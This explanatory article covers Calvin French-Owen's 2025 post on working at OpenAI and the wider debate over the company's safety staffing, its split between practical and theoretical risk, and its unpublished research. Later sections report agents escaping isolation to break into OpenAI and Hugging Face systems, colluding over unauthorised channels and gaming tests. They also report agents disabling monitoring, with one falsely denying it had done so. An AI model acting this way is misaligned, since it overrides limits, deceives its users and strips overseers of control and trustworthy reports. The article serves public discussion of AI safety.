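# Calvin French-Owen's "Reflections on OpenAI" and the debate over the company's safety culture

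## The author, the company and what the post says

"Reflections on OpenAI" is a long blog post about working at OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer, published it on his own website on 15 July 2025, three weeks after he left the company. Most of it is about daily work, such as how teams form, how people talk to each other and how products are released. One paragraph is about safety, and in it he says the company pays more attention to the dangers of AI than readers of its critics would guess. That claim brought him into an older dispute about OpenAI's safety culture, meaning the habits, incentives and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or profit.

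French-Owen was a company founder, not an AI researcher, when he came to OpenAI. He studied computer science at MIT, then worked from 2011 to 2020 on Segment, a start-up he co-founded, whose software combines a business's customer data from different sources. He was its chief technology officer. The communications company Twilio completed its purchase of Segment in November 2020 and put the price at about $3.2 billion (Twilio, 2020). French-Owen set aside 2021 for reading and research on subjects including AI, according to an alumni profile he wrote, *Calvin French-Owen SB '12*. AI Council's speaker biography, *Calvin French-Owen*, also lists time as a visiting partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC).

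French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in late June 2025. He writes that there was no "personal drama" in the decision and that he felt deeply conflicted about it. He had found it hard to go from running his own firm to being one of 3,000 employees, and he wanted a fresh start. He thought it quite possible that the quality of the work would draw him back.

### OpenAI and the departures of May 2024

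OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person in every area, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and products. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit has controlled that business throughout, including since a reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit also owns a large stake in the business, which makes one of the world's most popular consumer products. Much of the argument over OpenAI's safety record is about whether the charitable mission or the business takes priority when they conflict.

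OpenAI had itself raised expectations in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The superalignment team was to find out how to do this for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to humanity's disempowerment or extinction, which people in the field call existential risk. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, run it on a vast scale, and use the results to align stronger systems. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. It also said that this work was separate from its existing work on current models and on harms such as misuse, disinformation and bias, a distinction similar to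 one French-Owen would draw two years later.

The team lasted ten months. One of its two leaders, the co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, sat on the board that fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, the other leader, immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported the next day. That Friday Leike gave his reasons, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

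OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had started doing so weeks earlier.

People also disputed whether OpenAI had kept its promise on computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had fixed how to calculate the figure, so it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Five said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said the team had faced it from the start.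 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. By the end of the month, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, and Fortune (2024) noted that Altman himself was to lead it. In the same weeks, the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise the company.

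French-Owen started work that month. His post does not mention Leike or the superalignment team, but in a footnote he warns against reading drama into leaders' departures in general. He attributes roughly 70% of them to growth alone, since nearly everyone in the leadership was doing a drastically different job from two or three years before.

### Life inside the company

French-Owen modeled the post on Nabeel Qureshi's essay about the data company Palantir. He promises that it contains no trade secrets, says that the views are his own, and calls the post "my little window" into a big place. He says he wrote it because there was plenty of noise about OpenAI but little first-hand description of what working there felt like. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who linked to the post the day it came out, said he had not seen such detail on OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else.

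French-Owen begins with OpenAI's growth. The company had a little over 1,000 employees when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later, by which time he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He writes that everything breaks when a company grows that fast, from reporting lines to hiring. He says there was no single experience of working at OpenAI, because teams differed so much in pace and habits. Nearly all communication ran through Slack, a workplace messaging program, and he remembers receiving only about ten emails in his whole time there.

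Early on, French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter and was told "this doesn't exist", though he says it now does. Ideas came from the bottom up, especially in research. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that showed promise. The lead of the Codex team used to tell him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". French-Owen also saw drawbacks, in that unconnected teams repeatedly built the same thing, and probably nobody would work on a problem that researchers found boring or considered solved. When the leadership did choose a direction, it chose quickly and committed fully.

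He describes the company as very secretive and attributes this to outside scrutiny. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had told its own staff, and some Twitter users ran bots to detect upcoming features. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company had separate Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded revenue and spending figures more closely still. It also paid attention to Twitter, and a friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". If a tweet about OpenAI went viral, someone at the company would probably read and consider it.

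His best-known comparison is with Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where American scientists built the atomic bomb. He uses it to describe OpenAI's origins, not to liken its technology to a weapon. A group of scientists and tinkerers at the forefront of their field "happened to accidentally spawn the most viral consumer app in history", and only later wanted to sell to governments and businesses. People who joined at different stages therefore had different goals. He thought those who had been there longest were the most likely to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a nonprofit working for the public good.

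The post's tone is warm throughout. French-Owen most appreciates that anyone can use ChatGPT, even without logging in, and that most new models soon become available for start-ups to build on. He also found the company more serious than outsiders might expect, because it aimed to build AGI, hundreds of millions of people were using its product for things like medical advice and therapy, and it was competing with Meta, Google and Anthropic.

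### The Codex launch

The longest story in the post is about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it illustrates these habits. A user connects Codex to a code repository and gives it a task in plain words, such as fixing a bug. The agent then works alone on OpenAI's servers, in an isolated copy of the code, for one to thirty minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). It then returns proposed changes for a person to review. French-Owen worked on this cloud version, not the separate Codex tool that runs on a programmer's own machine.

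In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent. By February 2025 it was using several internal tools and felt pressure to release a product as other firms' coding tools multiplied. French-Owen recalls that OpenAI had three or four rival Codex prototypes before it decided to push for a launch. He cut his paternity leave short to help. A week after he returned, OpenAI merged two teams, in what he calls a slightly chaotic way, and the sprint to launch began.

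The team built the product in seven weeks, counting from the first lines of code. It had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people on sales and marketing, and a product manager. When they needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet the launch date, they asked that group's managers and had two the next day. French-Owen worked until eleven or midnight most nights, woke with a newborn at 5:30, headed back to the office at seven, and worked most weekends. He had not worked so hard in nearly a decade. On the last night, five of them stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the main body of server code, and they were back at eight for the announcement.

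OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 as a research preview for some of its paying customers. At first, the agent had no internet access while it worked. On 3 June, OpenAI made internet access available and opened Codex to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. French-Owen lists what the team built, from the system that runs the isolated containers to a model tuned for editing code, but doesn't mention safety testing. OpenAI wrote in its launch notice that it had trained Codex to refuse requests to develop malicious software, and it published an addendum on its safety evaluations.

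French-Owen measures Codex's usage with a public count of pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. Codex had produced 630,000 of them in the 53 days since launch, or about 78,000 for each engineer on the team. The count excludes work in private repositories. He doubted that he had ever worked on anything with so much impact. Codex has grown a great deal since then, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users by June 2026.

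### The safety paragraph

The passage on safety comes about halfway through the post, between praise for open access to ChatGPT and remarks on company merchandise. French-Owen opens it by telling people who read a lot of Zvi or LessWrong that safety is "actually more of a thing than you might guess".

Zvi is Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes very long commentaries on AI news, combining other people's statements with his own judgements. *OpenAI: Exodus*, his post on the May 2024 departures, shows what a regular reader would have learned from him about the company. It lists seven safety researchers who had left within six months, two of whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks. Mowshowitz saw these departures as part of a longer pattern of OpenAI losing its leading safety people, and took Leike's statement as confirmation that the company's culture had become toxic and "unwilling to take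 safety seriously".

LessWrong is an online forum where people have discussed the risks of advanced AI for many years. OpenAI has had defenders there, but they faced skeptical readers. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) tried to correct five beliefs about the company. One commenter replied that hardly anyone held three of the five, and that the effect of the piece was close to "safetywashing", or making a company look more careful than it is. French-Owen links to the front pages of the forum and of Mowshowitz's blog, not to particular articles. He uses them as shorthand for a general impression of OpenAI and does not address any specific charge.

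The rest of the paragraph is only a few sentences long and contains three separate claims.

1. **Many people work on safety.** French-Owen reports "a large number of people working to develop safety systems". He gives no figure and names no team.

2. **They work mostly on practical risks.** His examples are hate speech, abuse, the manipulation of political biases, help with making bioweapons, self-harm, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. He contrasts these with "theoretical" risks, his word for dangers such as an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate, or systems that seek power for themselves. Some people at OpenAI definitely work on those, he says, but from where he stood they were not the focus.

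3. **Most of the work is unpublished.** Here he criticises his former employer directly: OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

Earlier in the post, French-Owen writes that however often the press maligns OpenAI, everyone he met there was "actually trying to do the right thing". People often repeat this remark alongside the three claims, but it is a judgement about the motives of the colleagues he knew. The claims are about how much safety work the company does, what that work is aimed at, and how much of it outsiders can see.

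## Which risks OpenAI's safety work addresses

French-Owen's claim that many people at OpenAI work on safety is easy to believe, but it settles little without a total or a trend. If a hypothetical company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year while its safety staff grew from 50 to 100, an engineer there could accurately say that the safety staff was large and had doubled, and a critic could accurately reply that its share of the company had fallen from one in 20 to one in 30. OpenAI roughly tripled in size during French-Owen's year there, but he gives no figures for its safety staff.

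### Estimates of the safety staff

One estimate from French-Owen's first months at OpenAI suggests a steep decline in staff, though only in one kind of safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that August that the number of people working on AGI safety, meaning ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In Sharon Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record on safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but did not address the numbers.

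Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he gave the estimate, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. He also said some members of the dissolved superalignment team had moved to groups where they could do similar work. His figure is more than two years old, and it doesn't contradict French-Owen, because OpenAI could have lost half of a small group concerned with future systems while it employed many more people to make ChatGPT safer.

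During the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman in May 2026, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, put the total number of people working on safety at about 200. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he described separate teams for guardrails and testing, for the company's framework on severe risks, for alignment, for the rules on how models should behave, and for investigations. Most of those 200 might not have been included in Kokotajlo's earlier count of 16, so the two figures don't show that safety staffing grew twelvefold. Kolter said only that other teams were doing some of the dissolved teams' research.

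According to Palazzolo's *Org Charts* (2026), OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, so Kolter's figure is between 4% and 5% of the staff. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company planned to grow to about 8,000, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI would then need about 355 people on safety to keep the same share. The columnist Parmy Olson found the numbers alarming across the industry, writing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

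OpenAI's reorganisations make any trend harder to follow. In July 2026 the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, telling staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. Constantin explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that both sides agreed that separate senior people were responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagreed about whether this arrangement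 still amounted to a team.

### Where the practical and theoretical labels fail

French-Owen's second claim, about focus, is more informative than his first, but it depends on the words "practical" and "theoretical", which he explains only by example. His practical risks are mostly harms that people can already cause or suffer with a chatbot, such as hate speech or encouragement to self-harm. His theoretical risks, an intelligence explosion and power-seeking, would come from AI systems more capable than those he worked with.

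The labels combine how soon a harm could happen, how bad it could be, and whether a person or an AI system drives it. Some risks fit one label on all three counts. Hate speech already happens, does limited damage in each case, and starts with a person. An AI system seizing power would be a future event, driven by the system itself, with no obvious limit to the damage.

Help with bioweapons is on French-Owen's list of practical risks because a person could ask a chatbot for it today. But a successful weapon could kill an enormous number of people, so work on preventing it also addresses a catastrophic risk. Prompt injection is also hard to classify. A human attacker starts it, but the damage comes from an AI system acting against its own user's wishes, which looks to the user much like an alignment failure.

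OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, divides the dangers differently, into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It says that each category includes risks "from already present to speculative", and that the harm can range from one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity. Kolter, who leads a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the panel was "not just talking about existential concerns". Its work similarly ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

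Research on the two kinds of risk also overlaps. Goldman noted that people mainly worried about controlling future AGI had produced some of the most effective ways to stop existing models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Counting the people who work on each kind of risk can therefore mislead, because one project may address both.

Even so, French-Owen had reasons to call power-seeking theoretical. Prominent AI researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought in 2024 that the safety community was exaggerating AI's threat to humanity. The main argument for that threat relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that AI agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as power, because these help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher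 David Thorstad argues that the argument needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one.

### Three readings of the paragraph

Mowshowitz, whose readers French-Owen had addressed by name, replied briefly two days after the post appeared. In *AI #125*, an edition of his AI news roundup, he quoted the safety paragraph in full and wrote that it was "great to hear that this is the impression". He accepted French-Owen's description of the company and could believe that OpenAI did a lot of work he had not seen. But he was not reassured, and wrote that "their safety focus is not my safety focus".

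The technology site Gizmodo took the same description as good news. Its article *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* credits the company with a "robust focus on AI safety" aimed at immediate problems rather than "science fiction doomsday scenarios", and describes overworked engineers trying to stop people from tricking a chatbot into producing something harmful. "Robust" and "science fiction" are Gizmodo's words. French-Owen described how many people worked on safety, not how well they did it, and he did not dismiss the theoretical risks as fiction.

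One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that the paragraph made no sense. The commenter wrote that when readers of Mowshowitz or LessWrong worry about safety, they are thinking mainly of a misaligned intelligence explosion, so French-Owen had confirmed their suspicion by saying that OpenAI focused on other risks. The commenter contrasted this with an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Another commenter found the claim about safety badly out of touch, given how many leaders of OpenAI's safety teams had left or lost their jobs.

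The first objection is a good one, but it doesn't answer everything French-Owen said. Some critics had done more than complain about priorities. Mowshowitz himself had concluded in May 2024 that the company was unwilling to take safety seriously, and a large staff working on abuse, bioweapons and self-harm is some evidence against that. But that staff is no evidence that OpenAI was preparing for the dangers that worry Mowshowitz most. French-Owen agrees with the critics about the facts on that question, as does Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and remarked that little work on existential risk exists there.

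### OpenAI's case for learning from released systems

OpenAI would dispute that focusing on present systems means neglecting future ones. Its argument, made four months before French-Owen's post, starts from a change of mind about how AGI will arrive. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

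OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. It expects each system to be similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it. OpenAI therefore releases models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next generation, a practice it calls iterative deployment. This also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If that is right, much of the work French-Owen saw would help prepare for the risks he called theoretical.

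OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also said that some future models might be too risky to release in the usual way, in which case it would probably test them in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

Mowshowitz had answered this argument at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also before French-Owen wrote. He thought OpenAI's document was mostly very good and agreed that, for the moment and with proper precautions, releasing models did more good than harm. He mainly objected to the assumption that progress would be smooth. He expects phase changes, points where precautions that used to work stop working or no longer match the threat. Such a change could make a model more dangerous while also defeating the methods for controlling it, and experience with weaker models would give developers false confidence.

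He also drew a different lesson from GPT-2. The fears about it look silly in hindsight, but nobody knew that beforehand, and OpenAI tested the danger while it could still withdraw the model. He thought iterative deployment could be a great policy, but only if developers also used it to learn "when to stop". He suspected that the policy was "primarily a business case", and that it was essentially a coincidence that the case for safety currently supported it too.

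He also doubted OpenAI's plan to stack several safeguards so that one catches what another misses, because a model capable enough to get past one would probably be able to get past the others. The dispute is mainly about how much developers can learn about a highly capable system from a less capable one, and in July 2025 neither side had much direct evidence.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a year after "Reflections on OpenAI" was published, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.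 The models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated with each other through unauthorised channels.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It notified Hugging Face, locked away the research model and delayed some training. It also promised stricter isolation, more monitoring, and slower development when safeguards need time to catch up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view of the models' behaviour. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly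 "the last one we get".

Whether this was power-seeking depends on how strictly one uses the term. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test that many of them could not pass honestly. But some stopped pursuing their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like a modest form of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought these things as means to other ends. It falls well short of the strong thesis that Thorstad had questioned a month earlier, because it does not show that such agents would go on to disempower humanity. Still, the risk of an AI system acquiring unauthorized access was no longer purely theoretical.

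The incident partly fits OpenAI's case for learning from experience, because the company changed its safeguards after a failure that it survived. But the model involved was never meant for the public, so OpenAI could not have learned from its release in time, and it escaped from the kind of controlled setting that the company had proposed for risky models. OpenAI was also slow to learn from experience. One internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what was going on.

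Two smaller cases followed in October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how one agent turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team while making a repair. Another removed a monitoring tool from a program and falsely told the user that it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests for the behaviour and trying to make monitoring harder to disable. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe.

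French-Owen's other example of a theoretical risk has also become less remote. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. OpenAI directs its research towards this because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki also predicted that the boundary between human misuse and an AI system's own misaligned actions would blur, since an agent trained for malicious purposes may go beyond what its trainer intended. He added that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

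By late 2026, OpenAI's leadership was openly discussing the risks that French-Owen had seen get little attention at the company. This doesn't contradict his account of the year he described, when he said some staff were already working on them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, describe more recent work of this kind in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They list work on the causes of misalignment and on reading models' written reasoning for signs of it. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, nearly twice as many as Kolter's whole safety staff. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same autumn. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would work inside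 the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### The state lawsuits

Several American states have accused OpenAI of failing to address practical risks. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, both dated 30 October.

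These are allegations, and they don't show that French-Owen misdescribed his colleagues' work. He reported that people at OpenAI were working on self-harm, and a company can put many people on a problem and still release a product that handles it badly. The suits count more against Gizmodo's approving reading, in which OpenAI sets aside distant dangers to concentrate on immediate ones. If the states prove their case, OpenAI will have fallen short on a danger that French-Owen listed among its main concerns.

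California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, is about the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in its August account of the incident that the models were running with reduced safeguards. It said it had wanted to find out what they could do before deciding which protections a public release would need.

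## Safety research that OpenAI does not publish

French-Owen's third claim, that most of OpenAI's safety work is unpublished, is the one on which he sides with the company's critics. In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), OpenAI promised to share its alignment research whenever this was safe, because it wanted "every AGI developer to use the world's best alignment techniques". The promise did not cover work on abuse or hate speech, which French-Owen saw more of.

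### The exchange on LessWrong

Rauno Arike, an AI safety researcher, quoted French-Owen's paragraph on LessWrong and asked what kept OpenAI from publishing more. He thought Anthropic had shown that a company could publish most safety research without revealing secrets about its models. He also thought publishing would improve OpenAI's reputation, at least among LessWrong readers. He wondered whether OpenAI feared helping its competitors or just didn't want to spend the time.

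Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI at the time, disputed the premise. He replied that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk and that the unpublished work was usually about practical risks. He added that there "just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period".

Whether this contradicts French-Owen depends on what he meant by "the work". His sentence about publication comes straight after his remarks on theoretical risks, so he may have meant that OpenAI keeps most of its research on those risks private. Gao said the opposite, and he was better placed to know, because he did such research while French-Owen built a coding product. But if French-Owen meant safety work of every kind, both men can be right. Suppose OpenAI published 10 of its 90 projects on practical risks and eight of its 10 on existential risk. It would have left 82 of the 100 projects unpublished, as French-Owen says,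 but published most of its work on existential risk, as Gao says.

The broader meaning fits French-Owen's paragraph better, since he was explaining why outsiders underestimate how much safety work OpenAI does. Gao's answer still weakens the advice that OpenAI should "get it out there". Publishing more might improve the company's reputation for handling abuse or self-harm, but it wouldn't reveal a large hidden effort on the risks that LessWrong readers care about most.

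Another commenter suggested that OpenAI avoided publishing such research because it didn't want to draw attention to existential risk. Gao said he had never met pushback of that kind. He thought the company gave people little reason to do the research because it valued acting in the real world over academic papers and rewarded staff accordingly. He expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he considered important.

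Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company elsewhere, replied that he did encounter such pushback "in a few different projects and contexts", according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post. Gao then qualified his own account. People he trusted had told him that OpenAI had probably blocked some publications on existential risk, and he said he might just have been lucky. He also described himself as unusually willing to ignore incentives.

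Gao's estimate that most of this research comes out could be right even if a few projects were blocked. Neither he nor Adler named the projects or gave numbers, so their exchange doesn't show how common the problem was. It does suggest that counting finished but unpublished papers would understate the problem, because some researchers who expect trouble will never start the work.

### Why a company might withhold safety research

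*On closed-door AI safety research* is a post by a participant in the MATS research programme on AI safety. The writer was confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research private but much less sure why. The post introduces the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important research for commercial gain, though the writer thought more ordinary causes probably explained most unpublished work.

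The most ordinary explanation for unpublished safety research is that a good paper takes a long time to write, and a team under pressure to fix problems before the next release may never get to it. Much safety engineering also consists of small improvements to known methods, which researchers may not consider worth a paper. This explanation fits Gao's description of a company that rewards people for shipping, and it applies most naturally to the practical work that he said stayed private.

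The risk of misuse gives a company a better reason for secrecy. If testers find a way past the safeguards of a model already in public use, publishing the details would help others do the same. A company might also hold back early results that people could easily misread. More speculatively, training on published research about AI misbehaviour may make future models more likely to misbehave, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment".

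Commercial value is harder to separate from safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique and then made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company that discovers something similar today may not want to share it with rivals. Gao's comments suggest that this matters at OpenAI in particular. He wrote that the company explicitly encourages safety work that also makes models more capable, and that colleagues were generally confused when he said he preferred work that did not. Favouring research with both uses makes more of a company's safety research commercially sensitive.

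Safety can also be a selling point. A company known as the only safe one could attract business customers, and one that had quietly prepared for stricter laws would have an advantage when they took effect. As a precedent, the post's author cited a 2025 interview study of self-driving car firms, whose staff treated safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. One commenter doubted that the comparison extended to existential risk, arguing that a customer benefits directly from a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of extinction, so the customer has little reason to pay one supplier extra for it. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap, since a model that secretly diverts computing power would alarm both businesses and safety researchers. If the commenter is mostly right, competition gives companies more reason to hide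 practical safety work than work on existential risk, which is again the pattern Gao described.

Fear of bad publicity discourages publication, perhaps most strongly for research on catastrophic dangers. A company may not want to publish a problem that it hasn't solved, or a remedy that it considers too expensive to use. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the author that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially when "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". Another commenter pointed to Anthropic's reports that its model Claude had blackmailed people in tests. Many news articles then attacked Claude, and Anthropic received worse coverage than its competitors because it had been more open.

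There is little testimony about OpenAI, and not all of it is negative. Another former employee said that the superalignment team had mostly been free to publish before OpenAI dissolved it. The same person said that breakthroughs tended to spread informally between companies. This informal sharing makes secrecy less harmful to laboratories whose staff know each other, but it does little for outside researchers.

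OpenAI doesn't seem unusual in withholding work. The post cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun embargoing "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said DeepMind had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. At Anthropic, one researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, and another said staff were "generally very free to publish things". Both added that Anthropic doesn't publish everything, since its teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Arike was therefore right that a competitor published more freely, although the evidence for Anthropic's policy comes from its own employees.

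### What outsiders can count

Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to measure published safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which came out before French-Owen's post. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released from January 2022 to July 2024, using the companies' websites and a search for preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the 80 papers on developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the single category that fitted it best. They corrected their first version because an error in their code had left out relevant papers.

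Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the human feedback used in training, and 19 were about interpretability, translating a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. Ten were about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only three were about power-seeking, one of French-Owen's two theoretical risks. The researchers found none on controlling a model that might already be working against its developer. These totals combine the three companies, so they don't show OpenAI's own priorities.

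Delaney and colleagues warned that their study left out unpublished research and research that companies share in other forms, which was potentially a significant limitation. The mix of research that companies publish may also differ from the mix they actually do. They noted that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it. They tried to compensate by asking which kinds of research the companies had reasons to do anyway, such as improving their reputation, complying with regulation or making a product more useful. But the study mostly covers the category that Gao said OpenAI did publish. Much of the practical work on French-Owen's list, such as preventing hate speech, falls outside it, so the study can't settle whether he was right about the rest.

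In his reply to French-Owen, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he couldn't judge the company by work he had not seen. He added that keeping it private "risks blunting the value of the work".

Unpublished safety work can still protect OpenAI's users, which answers part of Mowshowitz's point. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping someone build a weapon works whether or not outsiders have read about it, and may work better if they haven't. But other companies can't adopt a safeguard they don't know about, and outside researchers may waste time repeating OpenAI's work or wrongly assume that OpenAI is already doing work that it isn't. Outsiders also can't check whether a safeguard works until it visibly fails. That matters more for research on controlling future systems, where a failure could be very harmful, than for a filter that OpenAI can correct the next day.

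### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI started a blog for alignment research on 1 December 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook and says the blog will publish work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. Naomi Bashkansky, who had joined the alignment team in January 2025, wrote about it on LessWrong in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*. Speaking for herself, she said she had found more safety research at OpenAI than she expected, but that it "didn't really have a place to go". She said it was often too short or informal for the company's main blog, and that most OpenAI researchers did not use LessWrong.

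Bashkansky's account supports French-Owen more directly than anything in the earlier exchange, because it comes from inside the alignment team. It also complicates Gao's claim that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk. Gao may have been thinking of substantial projects, while Bashkansky was describing notes and smaller results. Still, some alignment work evidently went unpublished because it had no suitable outlet.

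The new openness also drew criticism. *Hello World* describes OpenAI's research as aimed at safely developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement. One LessWrong reader was sad that the safety team treated this as settled instead of first asking whether anyone could do it safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the company should not build such systems if it couldn't make them safe, and OpenAI added a footnote saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. Without the blog, OpenAI would have had less reason to clarify its position.

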